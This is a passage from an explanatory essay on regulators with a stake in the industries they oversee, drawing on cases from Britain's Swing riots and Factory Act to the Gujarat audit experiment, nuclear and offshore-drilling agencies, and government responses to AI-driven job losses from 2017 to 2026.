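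The magistrates and the ministers had different responsibilities. Under the Poor Law, England's early system of welfare, each parish supported its own poor through a local tax. A farmer who bought a threshing machine kept the savings in wages, while his neighbours helped pay to support the labourers he no longer needed. This is the same kind of externality as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, with higher local taxes in place of lost sales. Magistrates were usually local landowners, so they had a financial reason to object to the machines, and they also had barns that a crowd could burn. Most ministers were large landowners too, some in counties where there had been riots. But they were responsible for order in the whole country and worried that concessions in one county would encourage riots in the next.

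The central government had little to gain from threshing machines. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that threshing machines weren't profitable. Ministers protected them anyway, which suggests that they cared about property and public order at least as much as about growth. If only the government's economic stake had mattered, ministers would have been more indifferent to the machines' destruction.

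Local promises to the labourers were not always kept either. In north-west Wiltshire, early increases in wages and poor relief helped to keep the protests moderate. Elsewhere, employers and parishes soon cut wages they had raised out of fear. On 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the magistrates at Petworth to complain that their parish had already broken its agreement. The parish had less reason to pay what it had promised once the crowd was no longer dangerous.

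### The Factory Act of 1833

Less than three years after the Swing riots, Parliament restricted the textile industry, one of the country's most important. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. It limited children under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 a week, and those under 18 to twelve hours a day and 69 a week. It also banned night work for everyone under 18 and required younger children to attend school for two hours a day.

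The pressure came from mill workers in the north of England and their allies, many of them Tories. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire estate manager, organised much of the campaign, while Michael Sadler and later Lord Ashley led it in Parliament. The campaigners wanted a ten-hour day for everyone under 18, and expected adults' hours to fall too because mills relied so heavily on young workers. Mill owners persuaded the government to set up a royal commission, which recommended stricter limits for the youngest children but none for adults. Employers could then keep their mills running by using children in shifts. The Act did restrict the mills, but the government also used it to avoid a tougher law.

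Britain's Factory Act of 1833 worked better than earlier laws because of how the state enforced it. Employers had largely ignored the Acts of 1802 and 1819, which relied on local magistrates, some of whom were mill owners or their friends. The 1833 Act created four inspectors, paid by the central government, who could enter mills, question workers, issue binding rules, and convict and fine employers themselves. These inspectors were early predecessors of today's independent regulators.

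Four inspectors could not closely supervise about 3,000 mills, even with assistants. The maximum fine was usually £20, which a large mill could easily afford. Inspectors also had trouble proving children's ages, because England did not begin civil registration of births until 1837. In the early years they generally tried to persuade employers rather than prosecute them. An 1844 act took away their powers to make rules and try cases, but it also limited women's hours and required mills to fence off dangerous machinery. An 1847 act introduced the ten-hour day for women and young people.

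The Factory Act is evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that a government never restrains an industry it profits from. Parliament kept the law after elections and changes of government, and later strengthened it. However, some of its supporters, including many Tory landowners, had little to lose because their income came from land rather than mills. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the Act even helped large steam-powered mills, because it fell more heavily on their water-powered competitors, which employed more children and needed long days to make up for time lost when rivers were low. Historians who stress the campaigners' religious and humanitarian motives would give self-interest a smaller role.

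The Act limited how long mills could employ children, but not how many machines they could install or how many adults they could replace. By making child labour less convenient, it may have encouraged owners to buy machines that needed fewer children. Parliament did little for the handloom weavers, whose skill the power loom was making obsolete, and in the 1830s it rejected proposals to regulate their wages. In 1834 it reformed the Poor Law to make relief harder to obtain outside a workhouse. A government can thus regulate conditions in an industry fairly reliably without slowing automation or compensating the people it displaces.

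### What carries over to modern governments

Britain and France differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a government's stake in machinery. Only France had a revolution, which alone could explain why French officials gave way. The contrast between magistrates and ministers in 1830 is more useful, because both worked under the same laws and faced the same riots. But many ministers also owned land and paid towards poor relief, and the magistrates were closer to the violence, so the cost of relief can't by itself explain the difference between the two groups.

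Modern workers may fare better than the British record suggests, because Britain's suffrage was narrow at the time. Neither the Luddites nor most of the Swing rioters could vote, and the Reform Act of 1832 still excluded most working men. They could influence the government mainly through petitions, which it could ignore, and riots, which it could suppress. Displaced workers in a modern democracy can vote against a government, though they may be too few or too scattered to remove it.

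The welfare state has also changed what automation costs a national government. When a machine displaced an English labourer, his parish paid for his relief and the Treasury in London paid almost nothing. Today a national government usually pays the worker's unemployment benefit and loses the income tax. Even without riots, a finance minister therefore faces a cost like the one that may have helped turn the Norfolk magistrates against the threshing machine.

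## Regulators with a stake in other industries: statistics, an experiment and official inquiries

Governments were regulating industries that they owned or promoted long before AI became a concern, and researchers have measured some of the results. We can use the records of power stations, telephone companies and textile mills to learn whether regulators go easier on an industry when they have a stake in it, and whether different rules would stop them, but not to learn how a government would treat a bookkeeper displaced by automation.

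### Public polluters and the officials who police them

American pollution law applies to public bodies too, so a city that runs a power station has to meet the same limits as a private owner. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how often public and private owners break the law and how regulators respond. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water suppliers under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about a tenth of the power plants, a fifth of the hospitals and nine-tenths of the water suppliers. The comparison adjusts for factors including past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states.

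| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or wrongly treated drinking water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failing to test water or report the results | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air pollution violation | About 1% less likely | No |
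| A fine for an air pollution violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement over drinking water | About 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public owners break the law more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators let them off, where only the difference in fines is clear. If regulators treated public and private water suppliers alike, a gap in enforcement as large as the one in the data would still appear by chance nearly one time in five.

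Konisky and Teodoro expected both differences. A private company can usually pay for new equipment by raising its prices, while a public utility's manager has to persuade politicians to raise water rates. Fines work less well on public bodies because the money comes from the public the regulator is meant to protect. No regulator can credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of official and court rulings over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through Congress.

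These reasons don't include profit. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants, while federal and state officials enforced the law, so a state official who spared a city's plant usually saved the state no money. The study is therefore a better guide to a government office that replaces its own clerks with software than to a government that owns shares in a company. An automation tax on such an office would mostly move money between public accounts. Intel, by contrast, is partly state-owned but still has private shareholders and reason to avoid fines.

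Some of the extra violations may also occur because public hospitals and utilities often serve places that private owners avoid. Adjusting for local income may not account for how much harder those places are to serve. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air pollution comparison to every kind of large facility, public owners still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

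### Telephone companies that governments partly owned

European telephone companies offer a closer comparison, because governments owned shares in companies whose income depended on a regulated price. Most of the European Union opened its telephone markets fully to competition on 1 January 1998, when many governments still owned some or all of the former monopoly. Most of the people a new company's customers wanted to call were on the old network, so the new company had to pay the former monopoly an interconnection rate for completing those calls.

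If newcomers send a billion minutes of calls a year to the old network, raising the rate they pay by half a cent a minute brings the former monopoly another €5 million a year. A government that owns 60% of the company gains €3 million of that, while the newcomers and their customers pay the full €5 million. EU law required the rates to reflect costs, but costs are hard to measure, and a regulator under pressure from ministers could choose a high estimate.

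Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, examined these rates from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries that then belonged to the EU. They found that public ownership of the former monopoly led to higher rates. They also recorded which of 12 safeguards against government influence each country's regulator had. The more independent the regulator was on this measure, the smaller the effect of public ownership.

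Johannes Bauer had earlier reached the same conclusion about ownership but found that regulators' independence made no difference. His study covered the same 15 countries in a single year, 2000. Edwards and Waverman think this was too little data to detect an effect. Their own data cover seven years, which is an improvement, but 15 countries are still few, and governments chose how strongly to protect their regulators. Governments whose ministers habitually interfere may write stronger formal protections than those whose ministers don't. That would make the protections look less useful than they are, so Edwards and Waverman also used a statistical method meant to correct for it.

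If they are right, a government with shares in a company bends regulation in that company's favour, and formal independence reduces the bias. But governments hadn't introduced all of that independence voluntarily. EU law required any member state that kept control of a telephone company to separate that control from regulation. The companies that lost from high rates could also easily notice and complain, since the rate appeared on every bill they paid.

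### Auditors whom the polluter chose and paid

Public and private hospitals differ in many ways besides ownership, and Portugal and Sweden also differ in many ways. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed a conflict of interest directly and chose at random where to do it.

Gujarat's government had encouraged polluting industries, and they grew faster than its regulator could inspect them. After farmers sued in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the state's High Court required the dirtiest plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile mill would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

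Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, four things changed over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
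- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

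Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the plant wasn't paying them. The old system had therefore given even capable auditors a reason to lie, and the improvement can't be due simply to better firms joining the new one.

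Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives the fall as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants that kept the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

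The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The board rarely imposed its toughest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened most plants more than ten times over the limit with closure or loss of power. So honest reports changed behaviour only where plants expected the board to act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

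The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could take the flat fee and still accept a bribe.

The board adopted only some of the changes. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, the board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it needed the High Court's agreement and did not begin until 2015. Random assignment and fixed fees then became standard practice. By 2019 the board had still not introduced independent repeat readings on site, and its own officials checked the auditors' reports instead. A former official said the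 board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept their old rules, under which plants certify their own compliance.

Gujarat is a partial counterexample to the sceptical argument. A state that wanted industrial growth helped test a stricter system and adopted much of it. But the state was under a court order, its regulator already wanted accurate information, and it postponed the check that would have made cheating hardest. The auditors were also private firms that the state could reassign. It is less clear who could impose a similar change on a government with a conflict of interest.

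### The Atomic Energy Commission

Some agencies have a *dual mandate*, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had one from 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. In 1961 the commission gave its regulatory staff their own director, but the same five commissioners remained responsible for both tasks.

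Criticism of the commission built up in courts and public hearings, rather than through a single damning inquiry, before Congress abolished it. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that its rules fell far short of what a new environmental protection law required. Hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. Until 1973, the division that developed new reactors also controlled safety research, and its leaders preferred to spend money on a new type of reactor. The commission had also withheld an updated study from the mid-1960s of the damage a severe accident could do.

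This was a conflict over money and attention within one organisation. Honest officials could neglect safety research simply because they believed that existing reactors were safe enough and that the country needed better ones.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and left development to a separate energy agency. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but no effective warning followed. The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

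This isn't surprising, since many of the new agency's staff had come from the old one. After the accident, the regulator became much stricter, and today the usual complaint is that it makes nuclear plants too slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Separating the two tasks didn't settle how much weight safety should get, because Congress could still change that when it wanted more power stations.

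### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department set up in 1982, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In the years before 2010 it typically brought in about $10 billion a year or more, making it one of the federal government's largest sources of non-tax income. Of the three agencies, it most resembles an invested government, because more drilling meant more public revenue.

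On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and oil escaped from the well for 87 days. President Obama's national commission reported in January 2011 that revenue had come to dominate the work of the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, at the expense of safety. Companies were drilling in ever deeper water, but the agency's money and expertise hadn't kept up. It had no rule requiring the pressure test that the rig's crew misread on the day of the explosion. For years it had wanted companies to adopt formal systems for managing safety, but the industry resisted and the systems remained voluntary.

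Some staff were also too close to the industry. The department's inspector general had already found that employees in a Colorado office that sold oil for the government accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with the companies' staff. Another report described inspectors in Louisiana who took hunting and fishing trips that companies paid for. These are signs of regulatory capture, but the national commission emphasized the money and the lack of political support for stricter rules more.

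The commission also compared the United States with Europe. From 2004 to 2009, an offshore worker was more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy department after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, and Norway had created a separate safety authority in 2004. The comparison suggests that regulation matters, but the separation of duties may explain only a small part of the difference, because Britain and Norway also differed from the United States in requiring companies to demonstrate that their operations were safe.

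By October 2011 the Interior Department had split the agency into separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety. It also made safety management systems compulsory. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that restructuring within the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced the rules. That year the bureau issued stricter rules for controlling wells, but in 2019, under an administration that wanted more drilling, it relaxed some of them. The bureau collected no revenue, but it still answered to the same Interior Secretary as the office that leased the seabed.

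### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power at home and abroad. Officials moved between promoting nuclear power and regulating it during their careers. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

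Japan's parliament set up an independent commission on the Fukushima nuclear disaster, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The company and the nuclear safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all electricity, but the agency didn't make the company prepare for one. The agency also let the company put off a review of earthquake safety that would have required costly reinforcement.

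The commission found that the power companies knew much more than the officials who were supposed to supervise them. Regulators relied on the companies for technical advice, and sometimes for reasons not to regulate. In the early 1990s, another government safety body asked power companies to help draft an explanation of why plants didn't need to withstand a long loss of electricity. Officials and companies also feared that a stricter rule would help people suing to close existing plants, since it would imply that those plants had been unsafe.

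A separate scandal showed more directly how the ministry's promotion of nuclear power had affected its regulator. In 2011 a power company disclosed that the safety agency had asked it to get local people to ask friendly questions at a 2007 public meeting about a plan to use fuel containing plutonium.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry. The law gave the authority's five commissioners independence and, with some exceptions, barred its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new authority has been much tougher. It set stricter standards in 2013, and by the end of 2024 only 14 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted. In November 2024 it formally refused a restart for the first time, because there might be an active fault under the reactor. Owners had meanwhile closed many older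 reactors permanently, partly because of the cost of meeting the new standards.

Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that separation can change what a regulator does, though the shock of the disaster would have made almost any regulator stricter. The change may not be permanent. In 2023, when energy was expensive and the government wanted more nuclear power, parliament moved the decision on how long reactors may operate from the authority's law to one that the economy ministry administers. The authority had accepted the related rules for ageing reactors by four votes to one. The dissenting commissioner objected that the change did nothing for safety.

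### Carrigan's doubts about separation

Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public policy, examines agencies with competing duties in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He finds that agencies that combined regulation with other work scored worse on average than agencies that concentrated on one or the other, based on the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes under President George W. Bush. But he doesn't think governments should always separate the two, because an agency that does both can coordinate them. An office that leases the seabed, for example, makes better decisions if it knows which areas are dangerous to drill.

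Carrigan also disputes the usual account of the Minerals Management Service. The agency had already kept its revenue collectors largely apart from the staff who oversaw drilling. Many of the collectors worked in Colorado, far from the Gulf, and checked whether companies had paid what they owed. He argues that the agency favoured drilling mainly because presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. In 1995 Congress reduced the government's share of deepwater proceeds to encourage drilling there. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama proposed opening new offshore areas to oil companies.

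On this account, the agency's structure could still be partly to blame, because two offices in different states still share a director, who decides which one gets more money and attention. But the account does explain why breaking up the agency changed less than its critics had hoped. If elected politicians want more oil, they can appoint a safety chief who agrees with them, whether or not another office collects the money.

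Carrigan's argument is in one way more pessimistic than the view he criticises. A government could fix a failure caused by a dual mandate by reorganising its agencies, but if the whole government wanted drilling, the conflict of interest would remain after any reorganisation that left the same politicians in charge. His explanation doesn't settle why politicians wanted more oil. Public revenue was one possible reason, along with cheap petrol, jobs and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

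His findings are compatible with Edwards and Waverman's, because splitting an agency and protecting it from ministers are different reforms. The European safeguards were meant to keep ministers out of regulators' decisions. The Interior Department's reform separated three kinds of work but left them all under one minister. Japan did some of both, and its regulator changed the most. This is no more than a plausible reading of so few cases, but it suggests that a future agency restraining automation would need protection from the government as well as the industry.

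### Disasters that lead to inquiries, and losses that don't

Official inquiries give a biased sample of regulators, because governments rarely appoint one unless something has gone wrong. Suppose that ten out of a hundred agencies with dual mandates suffer a disaster, and so do ten out of a hundred without them. Inquiries into the ten disasters at dual-mandate agencies could each find a conflict between promotion and safety and blame it, even though the conflict had made no difference to the risk.

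From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration had to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe, and over the following decades flying in the United States became much safer. Airlines and aircraft makers had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which may be why the dual mandate did less harm in aviation. Congress removed the duty to promote the industry in 1996, after the crash of a ValuJet airliner in Florida. Yet the agency later approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that it had delegated too much of the safety work to Boeing's employees.

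Inquiries are also prone to hindsight bias. A tsunami warning looks decisive after a tsunami, but the officials who received it had probably received many other warnings about things that never happened. The statistical studies avoid this problem because they include regulators and companies that never made the news. They support the more modest conclusion that a public stake makes regulation more lenient on average but does not make failure certain.

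Lost livelihoods are harder to trace than accidents. Investigators could identify the eleven people who died on Deepwater Horizon, the well that exploded and the officials who had approved the drilling, but nobody can identify the junior accountants a company never hired. In Gujarat, where auditors lied routinely, engineers could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. There is no equivalent way to check a firm's claim that it would have hired fewer people without AI. A regulator that was too lenient about automation would therefore have less reason to fear exposure than one that neglected an oil rig.

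However, people notice when they are out of work, even if they can't prove why. The residents around Fukushima could not tell that the sea wall was too low, and for years the agency's leniency caused them no visible harm. Rising unemployment would pressure a government well before any commission could establish the cause, but the government could just as easily respond by restricting imports or immigration as by restraining automation.

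## What governments have done about automation and jobs, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, governments have done more to regulate how employers dismiss people than to control how fast they automate. Reports about protection from AI often fail to distinguish the two. A rule on dismissal procedure might require a manager to check a dismissal proposed by software, or require an employer to offer retraining first, but the employer can still buy the software. A rule that slows automation makes the software more expensive, delays it or forbids it. A sceptic would expect a government that profits from automation to avoid rules that slow it, and to object much less to rules on procedure. In each case it helps to ask what the government stood to gain from automation, what workers stood to lose, what the government did and whether the measure lasted.

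### A tax credit, the docks and driverless trucks

In August 2017 South Korea, which has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, proposed cutting a tax credit for automated equipment. The credit fell from 3% of the equipment's price to 1% for large companies, and from 5% to 3% for medium-sized ones. The government was still subsidizing automation after the cut, but newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax. It made a machine about 2% more expensive for a large company, less than half the starting rate of Beraja and Zorzi's optimal tax. Earlier that year the European Parliament had voted for common rules on robots but rejected a tax on them to support displaced workers.

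The Korean cut didn't last. Business investment fell in 2018 and 2019, and the government temporarily raised the credit again, to 2% for large companies and 5% for medium-sized ones. In 2021 it merged the credit into a general one for investment. The theory of structural dependence would predict something like this reversal, but not that the government would first put its restraint into law.

By 2026 the South Korean government had moved on to preparing people for automation. When Hyundai Motor's union declared in January that no humanoid robot would enter a factory without its agreement, President Lee Jae-myung replied that the country couldn't avoid such technology and had to adapt. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, lists South Korea, Japan and Britain as countries where officials have floated some form of basic income for workers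 who lose their jobs to technology.

Britain has encouraged automation from the start. In January 2025 its government accepted all 50 recommendations of a plan to spread AI through the economy. That April it raised employers' payroll tax, adding about £870 a year to the tax most larger employers paid on a £30,000 salary. Companies could deduct the full price of most new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they bought it. The Treasury wanted revenue and probably wasn't thinking about automation, but the payroll tax makes workers more expensive relative to software. An automation tax would do the opposite.

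The most prominent American intervention against automation concerned ports. In October 2024 dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, soon settled its dispute over wages but not the one over automation. In December President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders, then wrote that the money automation saved was nowhere near worth the harm to American workers, and that the shipping companies were foreign. In January 2025 the union and the port employers agreed on a six-year contract that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals but allows partly automated equipment under staffing rules.

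Trump's government gave up very little by supporting the dockworkers. Much of the saving from automation would have gone to foreign shipping lines, whose profits the United States hardly taxes. The dockworkers paid American income tax, and they had just shown that they could close ports along two coasts. Trump also didn't have to pass a law or keep a promise afterwards. The contract limits automation at the ports until 2030, when the union can strike again to keep those limits.

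In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person on board any driverless truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). This would have greatly slowed automation, because a company saves little by automating a truck if it still has to pay someone to sit in it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that the state's vehicle regulators already had the powers they needed, and he vetoed a similar one in 2024. His business office had warned that the first bill would drive companies out of California. They could move to Texas, which allowed driverless trucks and where one company started a commercial service in 2025.

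Newsom's stated reason for the vetoes concerned safety regulation, and it may have been sincere. But the bill's supporters, including the Teamsters union, also wanted to protect drivers' jobs, which no vehicle regulator is responsible for doing. In his first veto, Newsom declined to slow automation but told the state's labour agency to look for ways to soften its effect on employment. If the sceptical argument is right, this is how we would expect a government with a stake in automation to behave.

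### Rules on dismissal by software

Newsom's next dispute with the unions was over the No Robo Bosses Act, or SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated systems in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. He vetoed it on 13 October 2025. According to HR Dive, he shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected that the bill would make even businesses with harmless tools send out notices and didn't directly address misuse. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he thought forthcoming privacy regulations already covered some of these uses.

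The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947, which the legislature passed in August. Its main rule forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone, according to McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer who relies mainly on such a system must have a person review the decision, notify the worker and give them access to the data. Unlike the earlier bill, SB 947 does not cover hiring or promotion. The duty to notify now depends on how much weight the software had in the decision, which addresses Newsom's complaint about harmless tools. As introduced, the bill also banned systems that try to predict how an employee will behave, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would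 Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026).

Neither text would stop a company from replacing people. SB 947 would protect a warehouse worker whose productivity score would otherwise trigger an automatic dismissal. But if managers themselves decide to close an accounts department because software can do the work, the bill requires nothing more of them. Fisher Phillips describes a separate proposal for 90 days' notice of lay-offs caused by AI, which would give the accountants three months to look for other work but would not keep the department open.

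The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. It classes software for hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring staff as high-risk. Developers will have to manage the software's risks and keep records, and employers will have to assign a competent person to oversee it and tell workers before using it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, after the European Commission argued that the technical standards weren't ready. The delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protections against badly designed screening software for another sixteen months. It makes little difference to the number of jobs, because an employer that met all the duties could still automate as much as it liked.

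### Chinese rulings on workers who lost their jobs to AI

Chinese employment law has more effect on automation, because it lets employers end a contract only for certain reasons. One is a major change in "objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to perform. Companies that had replaced people with AI argued that the new technology was such a change, but they lost in at least three published cases.

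A man the court calls Zhou checked the accuracy of an AI model's answers for a financial technology company in Hangzhou. In early 2025 the company decided that AI could do the checking. It offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, the presiding judge, Shi Guoqiang, reasoned that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, and that a cost advantage doesn't count as an objective change under the law. China Daily reports that the court also considered the 40% pay cut unreasonable.

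A Beijing arbitration panel had given a fuller explanation in a case that the city published in December 2025. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the worker, Liu, had collected map data by hand since 2009, until his employer switched to automated collection in 2024 and closed his department. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the panel counted a change as objective only if the employer could neither foresee nor resist it, like a natural disaster or a new law that forces a factory to relocate. The panel reasoned that adopting AI to keep up with competitors is a choice, so a company that dismisses people on that ground is passing an ordinary business risk on to them. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou had reached the same result for a graphic designer whose employer had replaced him with image-generating software.

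Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) calls the Hangzhou ruling a significant precedent. The Star reports that the authorities have designated it as a model for other courts. This is unusual enough to suggest that they want employers to take notice. However, the court left companies free to install AI. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, expects courts to ask whether circumstances really changed, whether the employer negotiated fairly without a large pay cut, and whether it offered training and another job. An employer that satisfied the courts on these points could automate the work.

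Zhou received about 260,000 yuan, a little over ten months' pay, but did not get his old job back. If the software cost almost nothing, the company would recover that sum within eleven months by no longer paying his wages. The rulings therefore act as a one-off charge for replacing an employee, much like the compulsory severance pay that Beraja and Zorzi suggest. Neither measure applies to companies that simply stop hiring.

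The charge also depends on workers making a claim. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes comments on the Beijing case from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, where users complained that most employees avoid arbitration because it is tedious and a record of it could put off future employers. They thought a company risked little more than the severance it should have paid anyway. The law is somewhat harsher than that, because compensation for unlawful dismissal is twice the ordinary severance of a month's pay for each year of service. But a company can still save money by breaking it. If a company dismissed workers with eight years' service each, paying them lawfully would cost eight months' wages per person. If it paid nothing and only a quarter of them went to arbitration and won, it would owe each of those workers sixteen months' wages, an average of four months' wages for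 each person dismissed.

Labour claims are becoming more common, and not only those about AI. Labour disputes in Hangzhou rose by 62% in 2025, to 12,359, according to a report by the city's court cited in Sixth Tone.

### Beijing's warnings and its October guidelines

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI+" plan that aims for AI-equipped devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also called for training and closer assessment of the risks to employment, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

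That summer Vice Premier He Lifeng had asked large employers what AI would do to their workforces. Some answered that full use of it could eliminate 30% or more of their jobs, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Mint's *China Wants Its Companies to Embrace AI—Without Firing Workers*. Late in 2025 the labour ministry told employers, particularly technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopted AI. Chinese companies have long needed official approval for large lay-offs. These people said officials now also ask companies to explain the lay-offs, and sometimes to prove that AI isn't the reason. The government didn't comment, so it is hard to know how widely officials apply this policy or what happens to a company that ignores it.

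On 23 October 2026 China's State Council published guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) counts 18 tasks, including an early-warning system for job losses and changes to the distribution of income. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, reports that the State Council encourages companies that introduce AI on a large scale to set an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected staff and help them retrain or move to another post. It also wants the effect on jobs assessed before AI projects go ahead if they could cause many job losses in industries where companies need official permission to operate.

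Most of China's guidelines on AI and jobs concern procedure and compensation, but one part would slow automation itself. Officials are to manage the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in labour-intensive industries to limit the effect on workers, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. AI should go first to dangerous work and to industries short of labour. No other national government covered here has adopted a general policy of slowing automation to protect jobs. But the guidelines mostly urge rather than require action, and local officials with AI adoption targets may not insist on caution.

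China's government has as large a stake in automation as any, so its conduct counts against the simplest sceptical argument, that governments that profit from automation won't restrain it. A desire to stay in power could explain that conduct. The economy is sluggish, youth unemployment is about 17%, and The Star reports that more than 200 million people are already in low-paid gig work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Mint, sees Beijing trying to balance social stability against productivity growth.

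The policy also costs the state little, at least for now. Employers pay to keep or compensate redundant staff, while the government saves on benefits and still gets much of the growth. Liu Qingfeng, a technology entrepreneur and member of the national legislature, has proposed a public insurance scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, which would shift the cost to the public budget. Chinese workers don't seem reassured. In August 2026, Pak reported in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that they remained vulnerable because the push to adopt AI comes from the country's top leaders.

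### Washington's order against state laws

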